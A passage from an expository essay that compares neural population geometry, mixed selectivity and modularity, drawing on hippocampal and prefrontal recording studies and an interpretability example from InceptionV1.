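The same variables appear in three areas, which counts against a strict version of the identity claim, where each abstraction has one location. This fits better with the redundancy condition for a natural latent, since an experimenter can read each variable from each area separately. Testing the mediation condition would require recording from two areas at once and measuring everything they share, which is much harder than training a readout for variables chosen in advance.

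The geometry can also appear through learning. Courellis and colleagues (2024), in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, recorded from single neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and ventral temporal cortex of neurosurgical patients. As the patients learned to make inferences in a task, their hippocampal neurons came to represent the task with a geometry that reflected its hidden structure. This supports one part of the shared-cause version, since a demand for inference seems to favour abstract representations. The other part is that modules appear under the same pressure, and the geometry of a population doesn't show whether they did.

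Calling the hippocampus a module for abstraction would also be premature. Samborska and colleagues trained mice on problems that had the same structure but different physical layouts. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex generalised across the problems, while those in the hippocampus were more specific to each one. The studies don't contradict each other, because the species and tasks differ, but the hippocampus evidently doesn't represent every kind of shared structure abstractly.

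### Neurons that respond to mixtures

None of this requires neurons that each represent one variable. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti and colleagues analysed neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects and their order. Many neurons responded to combinations of variables, a property called mixed selectivity. This variety allowed linear readouts to make many distinctions, but fewer were possible on trials in which the monkeys made mistakes.

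Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded from the hippocampus while people used a joystick to chase virtual prey. Here too, individual neurons responded to mixtures of variables, including the person's own position, the positions of prey and predator, and the direction of gaze. The geometry of the population's activity still supported generalisation across spatial position.

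Mixed selectivity, like the shared neurons in InceptionV1, counts strongly against the identity version only if modules have to be groups of neurons. For the table's first two neurons, changing the animal moves the activity along (4, −2), and changing the distance moves it along (2, 4). These directions are at right angles, so a rotation would completely separate "dog or cat" from "near or far", even though each neuron responds to both animal and distance.

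A successful readout doesn't show that the brain treats these directions as separate parts, or even that it uses them, as the motion direction in Saha and colleagues' networks showed. To test this, neuroscientists would need to change the activity along the "dog" direction without changing it along the distance direction, and see whether only judgments about the animal changed. An ordinary stimulating electrode can't do this because it excites the neurons near its tip, whatever they represent.
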